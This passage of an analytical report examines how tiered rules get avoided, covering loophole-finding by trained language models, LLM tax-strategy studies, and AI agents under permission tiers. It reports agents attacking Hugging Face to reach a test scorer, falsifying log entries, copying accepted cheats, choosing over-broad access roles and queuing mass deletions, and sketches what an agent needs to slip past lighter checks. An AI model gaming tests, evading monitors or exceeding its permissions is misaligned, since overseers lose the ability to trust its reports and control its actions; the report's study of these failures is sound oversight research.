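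Training made a larger difference once patches accumulated. An untrained model given the same growing list of patches matched only 42.81%, more than 18 percentage points below the trained one. Someone looking for gaps in an unchanging rule could do nearly as well by asking an untrained model repeatedly, but training seems to help more if the regulator keeps amending the rule.

The trained model trailed the best method on the other two sets, narrowly on the synthetic systems and by 8.5 points on the fictional ones. Liu's team explains that each of these systems has one concentrated planted loophole, so there is little left to find after the first success. That could explain why training gained little, but not why it did worse than sampling. Sampling also scored 16 points higher on the fictional systems than on the synthetic ones, even though the two sets have the same structure. If rewriting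 the setting can change a score that much, the trained model's 7.5-point lead on the historical set needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A better sign of general learning is that models trained on the historical systems did well on systems they had not seen. On the synthetic and fictional sets, the best of them scored more than 15 points higher than models trained directly on those sets. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

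Four other downloadable models, trained in the same way, matched between 46% and 52% of the historical fixes, so the result is not specific to one model. However, all four scored lower than the main model had before any training.

### Drug patents and the order of real reforms

In one historical system, the model played a pharmaceutical company under the Hatch-Waxman Act, the US law on approving generic drugs. A company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay the competitor's approval by 30 months. Under the original rules, it could get several of these delays in a row.

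The first patch in the training run limited the company to one delay per generic application, as Congress had done in 2003. The next patches restricted settlements in which the company pays a competitor to stay off the market. The Supreme Court had opened those settlements to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches capped the total protection a drug could get across its reformulations and limited the number of lawsuits per drug. Bills that Congress has not passed contain similar ideas.

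The cap on total protection is an aggregation rule. It counts the versions of a drug together, so a company can't get a fresh period of protection by making a minor change. The simulation produced the same remedy that regulators use against split cash deposits and split AI systems.

The match with history is weaker evidence than it looks. Three groups of reforms can occur in only six orders, so a random order would match one time in six. Gemini wrote the patches, and it and the trained model had probably both been trained on text about the reforms. Liu's team chose this case for closer study and describes the match as a tendency, because the training rewarded points, not historical order.

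### Size limits and tiers among the simulated rules

Some of the synthetic systems in SocioHack contain tier boundaries, although the study was not designed to examine tiered oversight. SocioHack planted ten types of loophole in these systems, three of which correspond to ways of moving to a lower tier. The "boundary case" type corresponds to bunching at a threshold. The "eligibility" type includes splitting, such as registering shell companies to claim a benefit several times. Another type includes routing business through countries with laxer rules. The published scores are averages over all ten types. With 20 systems, there would be only two or three examples of each type, too few to tell whether models are especially good at finding tier boundaries.

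One historical system covered airline certification and had lighter rules for aircraft with fewer than thirty seats. The model proposed a regional fleet made up entirely of nineteen-seat aircraft. Human reviewers recognised that this used the gap a later amendment had closed, but the automated judge missed it, perhaps because the plan only described an airline with small planes. The benchmark may undercount this kind of avoidance, because a company that stays small to avoid a rule can look just like one that is small for other reasons.

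The judge also missed a five-year plan that moved from exploration to extraction without mentioning the additional review that the later fix required.

The salary cap in the NBA, the US basketball league, is a clearer size limit because it restricts what a team can spend on players. In a longer run of 100 rounds, the model matched only 30% of the real fixes there, compared with 70 to 80% in four other systems that weren't built around such a cap. One system isn't enough to show that size limits are harder to get around, and the cap's many exceptions may have caused the low match rate.

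### Patches, penalties and self-checks

In those longer runs the model kept finding loopholes after its scores had peaked. It found 65 in the airline-ticket system, 64 in the drug-patent system and 12 under the salary cap. The patches often blocked the wording that had earned points but left the underlying gap open, so later plans could use the same gap while looking more compliant.

The patches still had some effect. In the final round, no plans passed in four of the five systems, and 17% passed in the airline system. The best airline score came at the start and the best credit-card score one round later. ThePrint accurately reported that a model kept finding ways around the rules after 100 rounds, but many of the later ones were worth little.

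Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole more than they reduced the total number found. When the team multiplied the penalties by 20, the model still found most of the historical loopholes. The penalties were for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, so a plan that followed the rules and avoided those outcomes could go unpenalized.

The team also tried several changes to the training process on three of the historical systems. The most effective one lowered the average share of fixes matched from 70% to 57%, but some settings made the result worse. The model rarely refused to write plans during training. When the team asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative, so a developer who relied on the model to report its own loopholes would miss most of them.

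### Memory, simulation and the missing frontier models

The historical loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have remembered many of them. Its most successful airline plan was a single paragraph that matched nine of the ten real fixes. The plan also recommended booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead in a private browser window, which reads like advice from a travel website. A plan this broad can get credit for several loopholes even if the model worked none of them out from the rules.

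The fictional systems partly tested whether the model was relying on memory. The untrained model matched 60.60% of the planted fixes in them, so it could recognise a loophole without the familiar names. But another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had generated most of the underlying systems from well-known types of loophole. Although people checked its work, the loopholes may still have been ones that language models easily think of. A stronger test would use real rules whose loopholes became public only after the model's training data ended.

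The experiment also depended on language models to simulate the institutions and judge the results. To check the judging model, the team had people label 100 pairs, each containing a plan and a real fix. The model's verdicts agreed with the final human labels on 93 pairs. In the other seven, it accepted three false matches and missed four real ones. The first two human reviewers had agreed with each other on only 83 pairs, so the task is partly a matter of opinion.

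The simulator is a larger concern, because every reward depended on how it read the plans. Two reviewers checked its reading of each of 64 plans. It recorded at least one action in 46 of them, and both reviewers accepted its reading for 34 of those (74%). Some plans probably earned points for actions they did not quite propose.

In the other 18 cases, the simulator recorded nothing because the plan described legitimate conduct that matched no action on its list. This suggests that some of the lists consisted largely of exploits. If so, an honest plan had little chance of scoring, and the rewards pushed the model toward loopholes. It would then be misleading to say that the model found loopholes unprompted, even though the instructions never mentioned them.

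To check whether the model had merely learned what the simulator scores highly, the team showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and mostly favoured whichever plan came first. This is only mildly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce plans that score well even if the model can't say in advance which plans will.

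Nobody carried out any of the plans. A model can suggest registering five subsidiaries in seconds, but registering them takes money, signatures and people willing to accept the legal risk. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong that responds to the experiment, notes that such obstacles have long limited avoidance and argues that AI reduces them too. That is plausible for legal research and paperwork, but less so for redesigning a chip or finding a partner who won't talk to the regulator.

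Clark found the results unsurprising and described the tasks as capability tests with a little moral ambiguity added. That seems right, because the model was playing for points in a game and no one had told it to respect the rules' purpose. The results are better evidence of what it can find than of what it would do in a real job. Studies of AI agents at work provide more direct evidence of how they behave there.

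The experiment included no closed frontier models, the strongest systems that companies offer without releasing the weights. Liu told *Science* that cost had led the team to use a relatively weak model and that more powerful ones might discover more loopholes. In a related study, *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. Closed models and the stronger open ones could identify the ambiguity and exploit it. A model could, for example, give one biscuit to a user who asked for "some" of them. This is much easier than finding a gap in a securities law, but the result suggests that the basic skill is not confined to small open models.

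### Models that were asked for loopholes

In earlier studies, researchers asked models for loopholes directly. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme collected 36 known US tax-minimisation strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 7.

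Memory probably helped less here than in SocioHack. The public descriptions of these strategies leave out the details because the tax authority doesn't want to publish instructions. A model that had memorised the answers should also have got more than a third of them right, and an answer could get full marks without resembling the known strategy.

One of o1-preview's answers was a tax strategy that appeared to be entirely new. It would give the taxpayer most of a loss and pass most of the matching gain to other people in the same tax year. The expert gave it full marks, which meant that it would work legally under the laws supplied. In a later article, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same three researchers wrote that the strategy would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the authorities, but they still called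 it a "wake-up call". A plausible new scheme that fails in court can still use up a tax agency's time and money, particularly if many people try it before the court rules.

The models were also poor at recognising schemes that did not work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy would fail. Three newer reasoning models still called between 12 and 20 of the broken strategies viable. A taxpayer who followed the models' advice would often have a worthless scheme, and a regulator who used the models to look for gaps would get many false alarms.

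In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) gave the language model a much smaller role. The model translated descriptions of companies and tax rules into code. People prepared most of the formal rules, and a conventional search program looked for profitable arrangements. The program could set up subsidiaries in several countries and license a patent among them. It then ranked, by after-tax profit, the arrangements that did the same business.

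If the tax rules had treated these arrangements alike, the profits would have been nearly equal. Sharp jumps in the ranking therefore pointed to possible loopholes. The most profitable arrangements had the main features of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a real scheme that multinational companies used until about 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

Another program learned a rule for telling the avoidance arrangements from the others. Fratrič and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy, 83.3% precision and an F1 score of 0.743. F1 combines precision with the share of avoidance cases caught, so these figures imply that the rule caught about 67% of them. The paper gives the share caught as 99.4% and lists 67% as the figure for correctly cleared cases, so it seems to have swapped the two labels. The system also searched for a famous scheme among laws the researchers had chosen for their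 relevance to it. Finding an unknown scheme in a full tax code would be far harder.

Models had the lowest success rates in *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), which tested them on newly planted flaws. Lawyers altered existing laws in small ways that looked harmless but broke something important. In one case, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct that the law would normally forbid. Six models compared the original with the altered version and looked for serious defects. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, and the others scored between about 2% and 7%.

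The gap between 10% and SocioHack's 61% is probably due more to the tasks than the models, since Qwen3-30B-A3B dates from the same period and was no stronger. In SocioHack, the model had sixty tries at a list of loopholes that people had already exploited. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer per puzzle, which no one had written about, and gave no credit for finding another real defect. Even so, their results suggest that mid-2025 models found known kinds of loophole much more easily than an unfamiliar flaw hidden in definitions. Far stronger models are available now, so the 10% doesn't show the limit of what current models can do.

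### Testing a draft rule before it takes effect

Yulan He, one of Liu's co-authors, told *Science* that governments could use the same method to audit a regulation for potential loopholes before making it. Fratrič and colleagues propose testing every new law publicly and storing the results in an open database. Sadler and Sherburn's task was close to such an audit, since they told the models to review each law for Australia's parliamentary drafting office before it took effect.

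Someone drafting a tiered rule could borrow Fratrič and colleagues' comparison of equivalent arrangements. The drafter would describe an activity, have a model propose many ways of organising it and record the tier of each one. Arrangements that do the same work but fall in different tiers show where the boundary depends on how the work is organised. This test should quickly turn up the exempt CV search and the high-risk shortlisting tool in the EU's draft guidelines. US officials could also have used it to check how the 2022 chip rule would treat an A100 with a slower data link.

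A drafter could first test the method on an old version of a rule whose loopholes are already known, to see how many it finds. SocioHack's historical set is suited to this, provided the drafter allows for the possibility that the model learned about those loopholes in training. If the method finds six out of ten loopholes in an old rule and then finds none in a new one, that is weak evidence that the new rule has none.

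Experts would still have to check the results, which Liu's team describes as hypotheses. This could take a lot of their time if the models were as inclined to approve broken schemes as those in the tax study. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of an expert's time to construct and verify each of their 36 strategies, and many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Drafters would therefore have to start with the most harmful gaps.

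Publishing the results also carries a risk, because people could use a list of gaps in a draft to exploit them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to researchers at the tax authority but released only five to the public. Fratrič and colleagues' open database would let outsiders check the government's work, but it would also show every taxpayer the gaps that the legislature had not yet closed. Testing in private and publishing the results only after the final text is ready would avoid some of that problem.

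Whether regulators or firms gain more from these tools depends largely on timing. *Can we rely on law* argues that regulators have the advantage if they prepare, since they choose when to publish a rule and could first spend months testing it with the best models. But a published rule stays the same while models improve. The essay imagines a bill drafted in 2027 with the help of a leading model. By the time it comes into force three months later, newer models have found loopholes that the first one missed. Firms can also search for loopholes in private, using facts about their own business that the regulator doesn't have.

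A single test before enactment would therefore become less useful over time. The regulator would need to repeat it with newer models, and would need the power to change the rule quickly when a test found a loophole. Even if BIS had found the gap that allowed the A800 before Nvidia did, this would have helped only if BIS could also have changed its rule in time.

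## AI agents under permission tiers: what incidents and studies show

The models that looked for loopholes in simulated regulations only wrote plans. AI agents run commands, change files and send messages, so developers sort these actions into permission tiers. The agent may take some actions immediately, an automatic check reviews others, and a person has to approve the rest. In 2026, agents attacked another company's servers, and in experiments they copied each other's cheating. Neither the attack nor the experiments clearly show an agent choosing a route because it was less closely watched.

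### From asking every time to automatic checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but sandboxes took effort to maintain. Users could also turn the prompts off, which is unsafe in most situations.

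In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an automatic check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and a guide on the independent site claudefa.st describe how auto mode sorts actions.

| Situation | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| The action matches a specific rule the user has set | The rule allows or blocks it at once |
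| The agent reads data or edits a file in its working folder | It goes ahead |
| The agent tries anything else | A classifier, a program that looks for risky actions, decides |
| The action would send code or secrets to an outside party | The classifier should always refuse |
| The classifier refuses three times in a row, or twenty times in a session | The agent goes back to asking the user |

When a check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission, so a long task gives it repeated chances to find a method the check allows.

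### Users who choose the lighter tier

Users already move much of their agents' work into lighter tiers themselves, without the agents having to seek those tiers out. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command.

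A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

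The automatic check allowed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring both kinds of approval would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through. On these figures, human approval adds almost nothing as a second layer. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping to ask for approval.

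Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable. They conclude instead that developers should design agents around what people need to exercise judgement, and warn that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight depends on. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This gives the paper some support, since people may judge better when an agent asks them less often about something larger, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

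The permission tier can greatly affect how often an outsider succeeds in hijacking an agent. Anthropic commissioned a test in which web pages and other material contained hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 5.83% of attempts with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic's latest models did so in 0.09% of attempts on average without any checks, and never in auto mode. Anthropic paid for this comparison with its competitor, though the testing company kept the scenarios from Anthropic. OpenAI has since updated its review system.

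### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on a little

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) explains why few developers can afford to run their most careful check on every action an agent takes. Storing every step is expensive, checking each one with another AI model adds computing costs, and a person still has to review whatever the model flags. Cybersecurity analysts, who do similar work, already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

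The usual solution is to run a light check on everything and a costly one on the few cases that look risky. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters for model outputs that break its policies, where this cut the added computing cost from 23% to about 1%. Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to running costs (an invented figure) and sends 2% of traffic to an analysis that would add 23% if run on everything. The analysis then adds only 0.46%, for a total just under 1%. The light check is therefore the tier boundary, and any risky output it passes by mistake never gets the closer analysis.

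Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to ration monitoring across whole deployments in the same way, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of checking on an action's stakes, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has by design. These factors can conflict, as when an agent emails meeting invitations, because the report treats scheduling as low-stakes but sending messages as irreversible. The EU's draft guidelines avoid some of this difficulty by judging an agent's linked actions together.

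More actions now need sorting into tiers, because agents increasingly change things instead of just reading them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tools for acting on the outside world, such as file editors and email senders, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use over sixteen months. Most of this use involves medium-stakes work such as editing files. But AISI also found that the number of published tool servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

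### What an agent needs to exploit a gap

An agent needs four things to exploit a gap between tiers:

- a picture of which route gets less checking
- a reason to prefer that route
- access to it
- little chance that anyone will discover the choice later.

An agent can often get information about the permission rules easily, because developers publish them for users and each refusal reveals something more. The goal of finishing a task may be enough to motivate an agent to avoid oversight, even without any hostility to it. The agent's access depends on the tools and passwords it has. The chance of later discovery depends on what the company records and whether anyone reads it.

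An agent may take the route with fewer approvals because it is faster or to avoid monitoring. The fourth condition matters only in the second case. An agent choosing for speed may not even notice that the route has less oversight.

Suppose an agent has to correct a company's web page. It can submit the change to a reviewer, which takes twenty minutes, or edit the live page directly. One agent might edit the page directly to save time and another to keep the reviewer from reading the change, but the logs of their actions would be identical.

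An observer could tell the two agents' motives apart only if the circumstances changed. If the reviewer answered instantly, the first agent would have no reason to bypass the review, but the second would still avoid it. If the reviewer automatically received a copy of every direct edit, the second agent would have no reason to bypass the review, but the first would still save twenty minutes by doing so. A log from one deployment rarely includes both of these changes.

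Claude Code's automatic check stopped a more ambiguous action inside Anthropic. The agent had tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The failed upload suggests that the agent was looking for another way to deliver the report, although the attempted publication looks like a deliberate leak when viewed alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log cases of misbehaviour and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Records of an agent's written reasoning can help such investigations, but these records sometimes omit what actually influenced the model.

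### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit specified flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

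Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended. The agents still tried to get a passing score, and most tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked by breaking into Hugging Face. METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 appeared to be mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 to find task solutions or other agents' work.

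Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. At least one refused to take part, and another persuaded a fellow agent not to email a researcher for access to data. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to alert a person.

The incident met some of the four conditions much better than others. The impossible tasks gave the agents a strong reason to look for another route, and weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment gave them access. But they were wrong about how their work was checked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal way to cheat within four hours. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. The agents believed the scorer would also inspect the record of their actions, so they spent days trying to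 defeat a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from humans.

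These agents therefore fit neither of the two motives neatly. They hid their actions because they thought it would help them pass the test. An agent like this might not care about secrecy in general but could still deceive any check that stood between it and a finished task, which is a serious problem for tiered oversight. But no agent in the incident had to choose between a closely watched route and a lightly watched one, so the incident does not show which they would have chosen.

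The findings about motive are also less certain than the counts of agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact the findings, although METR says any important redactions are noted in the report.

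Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" because that hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the attack possible. The timeline supports this objection. Heavy activity by agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, replaced the affected system and approved new experiments on July 7. By July 8, agents were communicating through the replacement.

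### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents on the message board influenced one another, but it is hard to tell how much. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. These 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched (6% if it launched 20,000). Other agents might have reacted differently to the same messages.

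Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to pass the test, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

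When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could see each other's code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied how many accepted cheats agents could see.

| Model | No cheat visible | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
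|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the table, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random once cheating had begun to spread. Timing could explain part of the gap, since cheating and cheating neighbours both became more common in later rounds.

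In a tiered system, this kind of copying could make the first of the four conditions much easier to meet. If one agent found a lightly checked route and left it in a shared record, the others would not have to find it themselves. This is an inference, because Vaid's agents copied a way to pass a test and were not choosing between permission tiers.

One experiment came closer to testing whether agents respond to what they know about the checks. Some agents read a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence and saw no example of cheating, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams without the sentence, 4 cheated. Knowing what the system checked was apparently enough to change the agents' behaviour. But they may also have taken the sentence as permission, which is Vaid's preferred explanation for much of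 the cheating.

Two other experiments changed what agents knew about the consequences of cheating. In one, the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In the other, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. The prospect of getting caught seems to discourage some agents, but many copy a method they can see has failed.

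Both experiments varied the signs of checking, but all the agents within each group faced the same check. Neither METR nor Vaid tested whether agents seek out more lightly monitored tiers, which would require giving agents two routes to the same result and varying each route's speed independently of how closely it was monitored.

Agents could also slow the cheating by warning each other. In one of Vaid's tests with a single cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite a warning. The technology site tbreak reports that in a DeepMind study of agents writing proofs, about 24% of agents audited fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

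### Better conduct and ordinary mistakes

Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Vaid cites an earlier study by Hu and colleagues in which an older version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's training may have improved since then, but the two studies used different tests. Newer models don't always cheat less, since GPT-5.6 Luna cheated more often than the much older GPT-4.1 whether or not it could see a cheat.

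The cheating also did not reliably carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

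Some dangerous actions look much more like poor judgement than strategy. In a second case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An agent trying to escape notice would have little reason to destroy so much of its colleagues' work. In a third case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the account. The automatic check stopped both actions, and the agent then found a safer method or asked the user.

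The agents that attacked Hugging Face also made many mistakes. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and some thought without good evidence that Hugging Face's servers might host part of the test. Several crashed their own runs while experimenting. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. These errors make it less likely that the agents were following a careful long-term plan to escape oversight, but they still coordinated a successful break-in.

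An agent can also do serious harm in a light tier without choosing that tier or trying to hide. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Among those where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm the user did not explicitly request, such as deleting data from a live system. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work, so the automatic check may not explain the whole difference.

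## How tier boundaries can be drawn to resist avoidance

In all eight cases, someone has changed a tier boundary or the checks around it, with mixed results.

| Case | Boundary test | Who classifies | Way of moving down | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank size thresholds | Total assets | Regulators, from the bank's reports | Staying small | Smaller steps, starting higher up | Less bunching at $50 billion, more below $100 billion |
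| $10,000 cash report | Cash per customer, bank and day | The bank | Splitting deposits | Daily totals, then a criminal law | Convictions, but also seizures of lawfully earned money |
| Off-balance-sheet conduits | Legal form of a guarantee | The bank, under regulators' rules | Relocating assets | Consolidation, at first with an exemption | Conduits grew under the exemption until 2007 |
| AI chip exports | Speed, later also density and memory bandwidth | The chip's maker or exporter | Redesign, rental abroad | More measures, a notification class, licences for remote use | Later redesigns gave up more power; rental stayed open until 2026 |
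| EU high-risk AI | Intended purpose | The provider | Relabelling, splitting | Judging linked systems as a whole | None yet, as the duties start in December 2027 |
| Compute thresholds | Training operations, in two states also revenue | The developer | Distillation, internal use | EU power to designate smaller models | No known case of deliberate avoidance |
| Simulated regulations | Points for listed outcomes | A second language model | Plans that exploit gaps | A patch after each loophole | More loopholes, many worth little |
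| AI agents | Type of action | User settings and an automatic check | Users loosen the settings | Automatic checks by default | Far more dangerous commands blocked than by people |

The cases differ most in whether the overseen party acts openly and whether anyone can punish it. Banks report their size every quarter, and Nvidia sold its redesigned chips openly. Neither broke a rule, so only a better boundary could have helped, not closer inspection. People who split cash deposits conceal their purpose and can go to prison, so detection and penalties matter more. An AI agent may also conceal what it does, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but it can't be fined or imprisoned. Permission tiers therefore need both good boundaries and good detection, because punishment can't make up for a weakness in either.

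### Scales instead of sudden jumps

A notch rewards small changes out of proportion to what they achieve. As Slemrod (2013) explains in *Buenas Notches*, the US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. Improving a car by 0.1 miles per gallon saves about $800 in tax on average if it moves the car across a step, and nothing if it doesn't. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that stepped incentives of this kind paid carmakers an average of $4,720 for each mile per gallon gained, when the environmental benefit justified only about $800. The resulting changes to cars cost society more than they were worth.

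Notches also affect people who would hardly respond to an ordinary tax. Kleven and Waseem estimate that if self-employed Pakistanis kept 10% more of each extra rupee, their reported income would rise by only 1 to 3%, yet they bunched heavily below the notches. When kinks replaced the notches for wage earners in 2008, there was no statistically significant bunching at the kinks.

In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, Fox and Goldin (2020) argue that lawmakers could often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale, on which a small change in circumstances has a small legal effect. In Germany in 2010, for example, the marginal income tax rate rose steadily from 14% to 24% between €8,004 and €13,469. Some duties can't be scaled this way, though. Slemrod finds it hard to imagine a smooth path between the full rules for value-added tax and the simplified ones for small firms, and a bank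 either takes a supervisor's stress test or doesn't. US bank regulators instead adopted smaller steps in 2019, but Siedlarek and Wang still found banks bunching below the new thresholds.

Even when a check is all or nothing, the chance of facing it can rise smoothly. Suppose a company reviews every payment of $1,000 or more and none below. It could instead review payments at random, with the chance of review rising from 10% at $100 to 90% at $900 and 100% at $1,000. The table shows the chance that a reviewer sees at least one part of a payment of $1,800.

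| How someone pays $1,800 | Sharp line at $1,000 | Rising chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | 100% | 100% |
| Two payments of $900 | 0% | 99% |
| Eighteen payments of $100 | 0% | 85% |

Splitting payments still helps a little, but it no longer guarantees that they will escape review. The drawbacks are that reviewers must check some harmless small payments that they could ignore under a sharp cutoff, and staff can no longer predict which payments will be held up.

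A notification class below the line is a less burdensome way to soften the jump between tiers. The US chip controls include one, which gives officials time to look at products that fall just short of needing a full licence. It adds paperwork for makers of harmless products and creates another boundary, and Nvidia's H20 chip stayed just below that one. Companies have less reason to avoid notification if officials rarely object to what they learn, but officials must sometimes object for the class to protect anyone.

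### Counting pieces together

In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. Going just over 120 square metres therefore added about 1,680 shekels to the yearly tax. Slemrod repeats anecdotes about people who bought two smaller adjoining apartments and knocked down the wall between them. An aggregation rule would add up the areas of adjoining apartments with the same owner, much as US banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the day.

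A rule that combines related pieces needs records that link them and a definition of which ones belong together. Under a narrow definition, a couple could escape the rule by putting one apartment in each name, but a definition broad enough to catch them would also combine the apartments of two sisters who happen to be neighbors.

Adding up the parts of a divided activity works when they share a unit, such as dollars, square metres or chips. A program that reads CVs and one that scores applicants have no common unit, so the EU's draft guidelines judge what the two do together. This kind of test is harder to avoid by splitting a system into parts, but someone has to be responsible for the whole system, and the maker of a harmless part may face strict duties because of what a customer connected it to.

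An exemption can undo this kind of test, as it did for the conduits. Judging a group as a whole can also hide differences inside it. Liberty Street Economics' *Capitalizing on Nonbanks* (2026) reports that the capital of US banks diverged sharply from that of the groups that own them after the Basel III international capital rules took effect in 2015. The groups' non-bank subsidiaries hold large reserves of equity. An overseer who cares about the bank itself has to test the bank as well as the group.

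### Choosing what to measure

Using several measures makes avoidance harder only if the rule combines them in the right way. A chip could escape the 2022 export rule by failing either of its two conditions. A rule that covers anything over either limit prevents this but also covers more harmless products. The 2023 chip rule took a middle course by pairing computing power with density.

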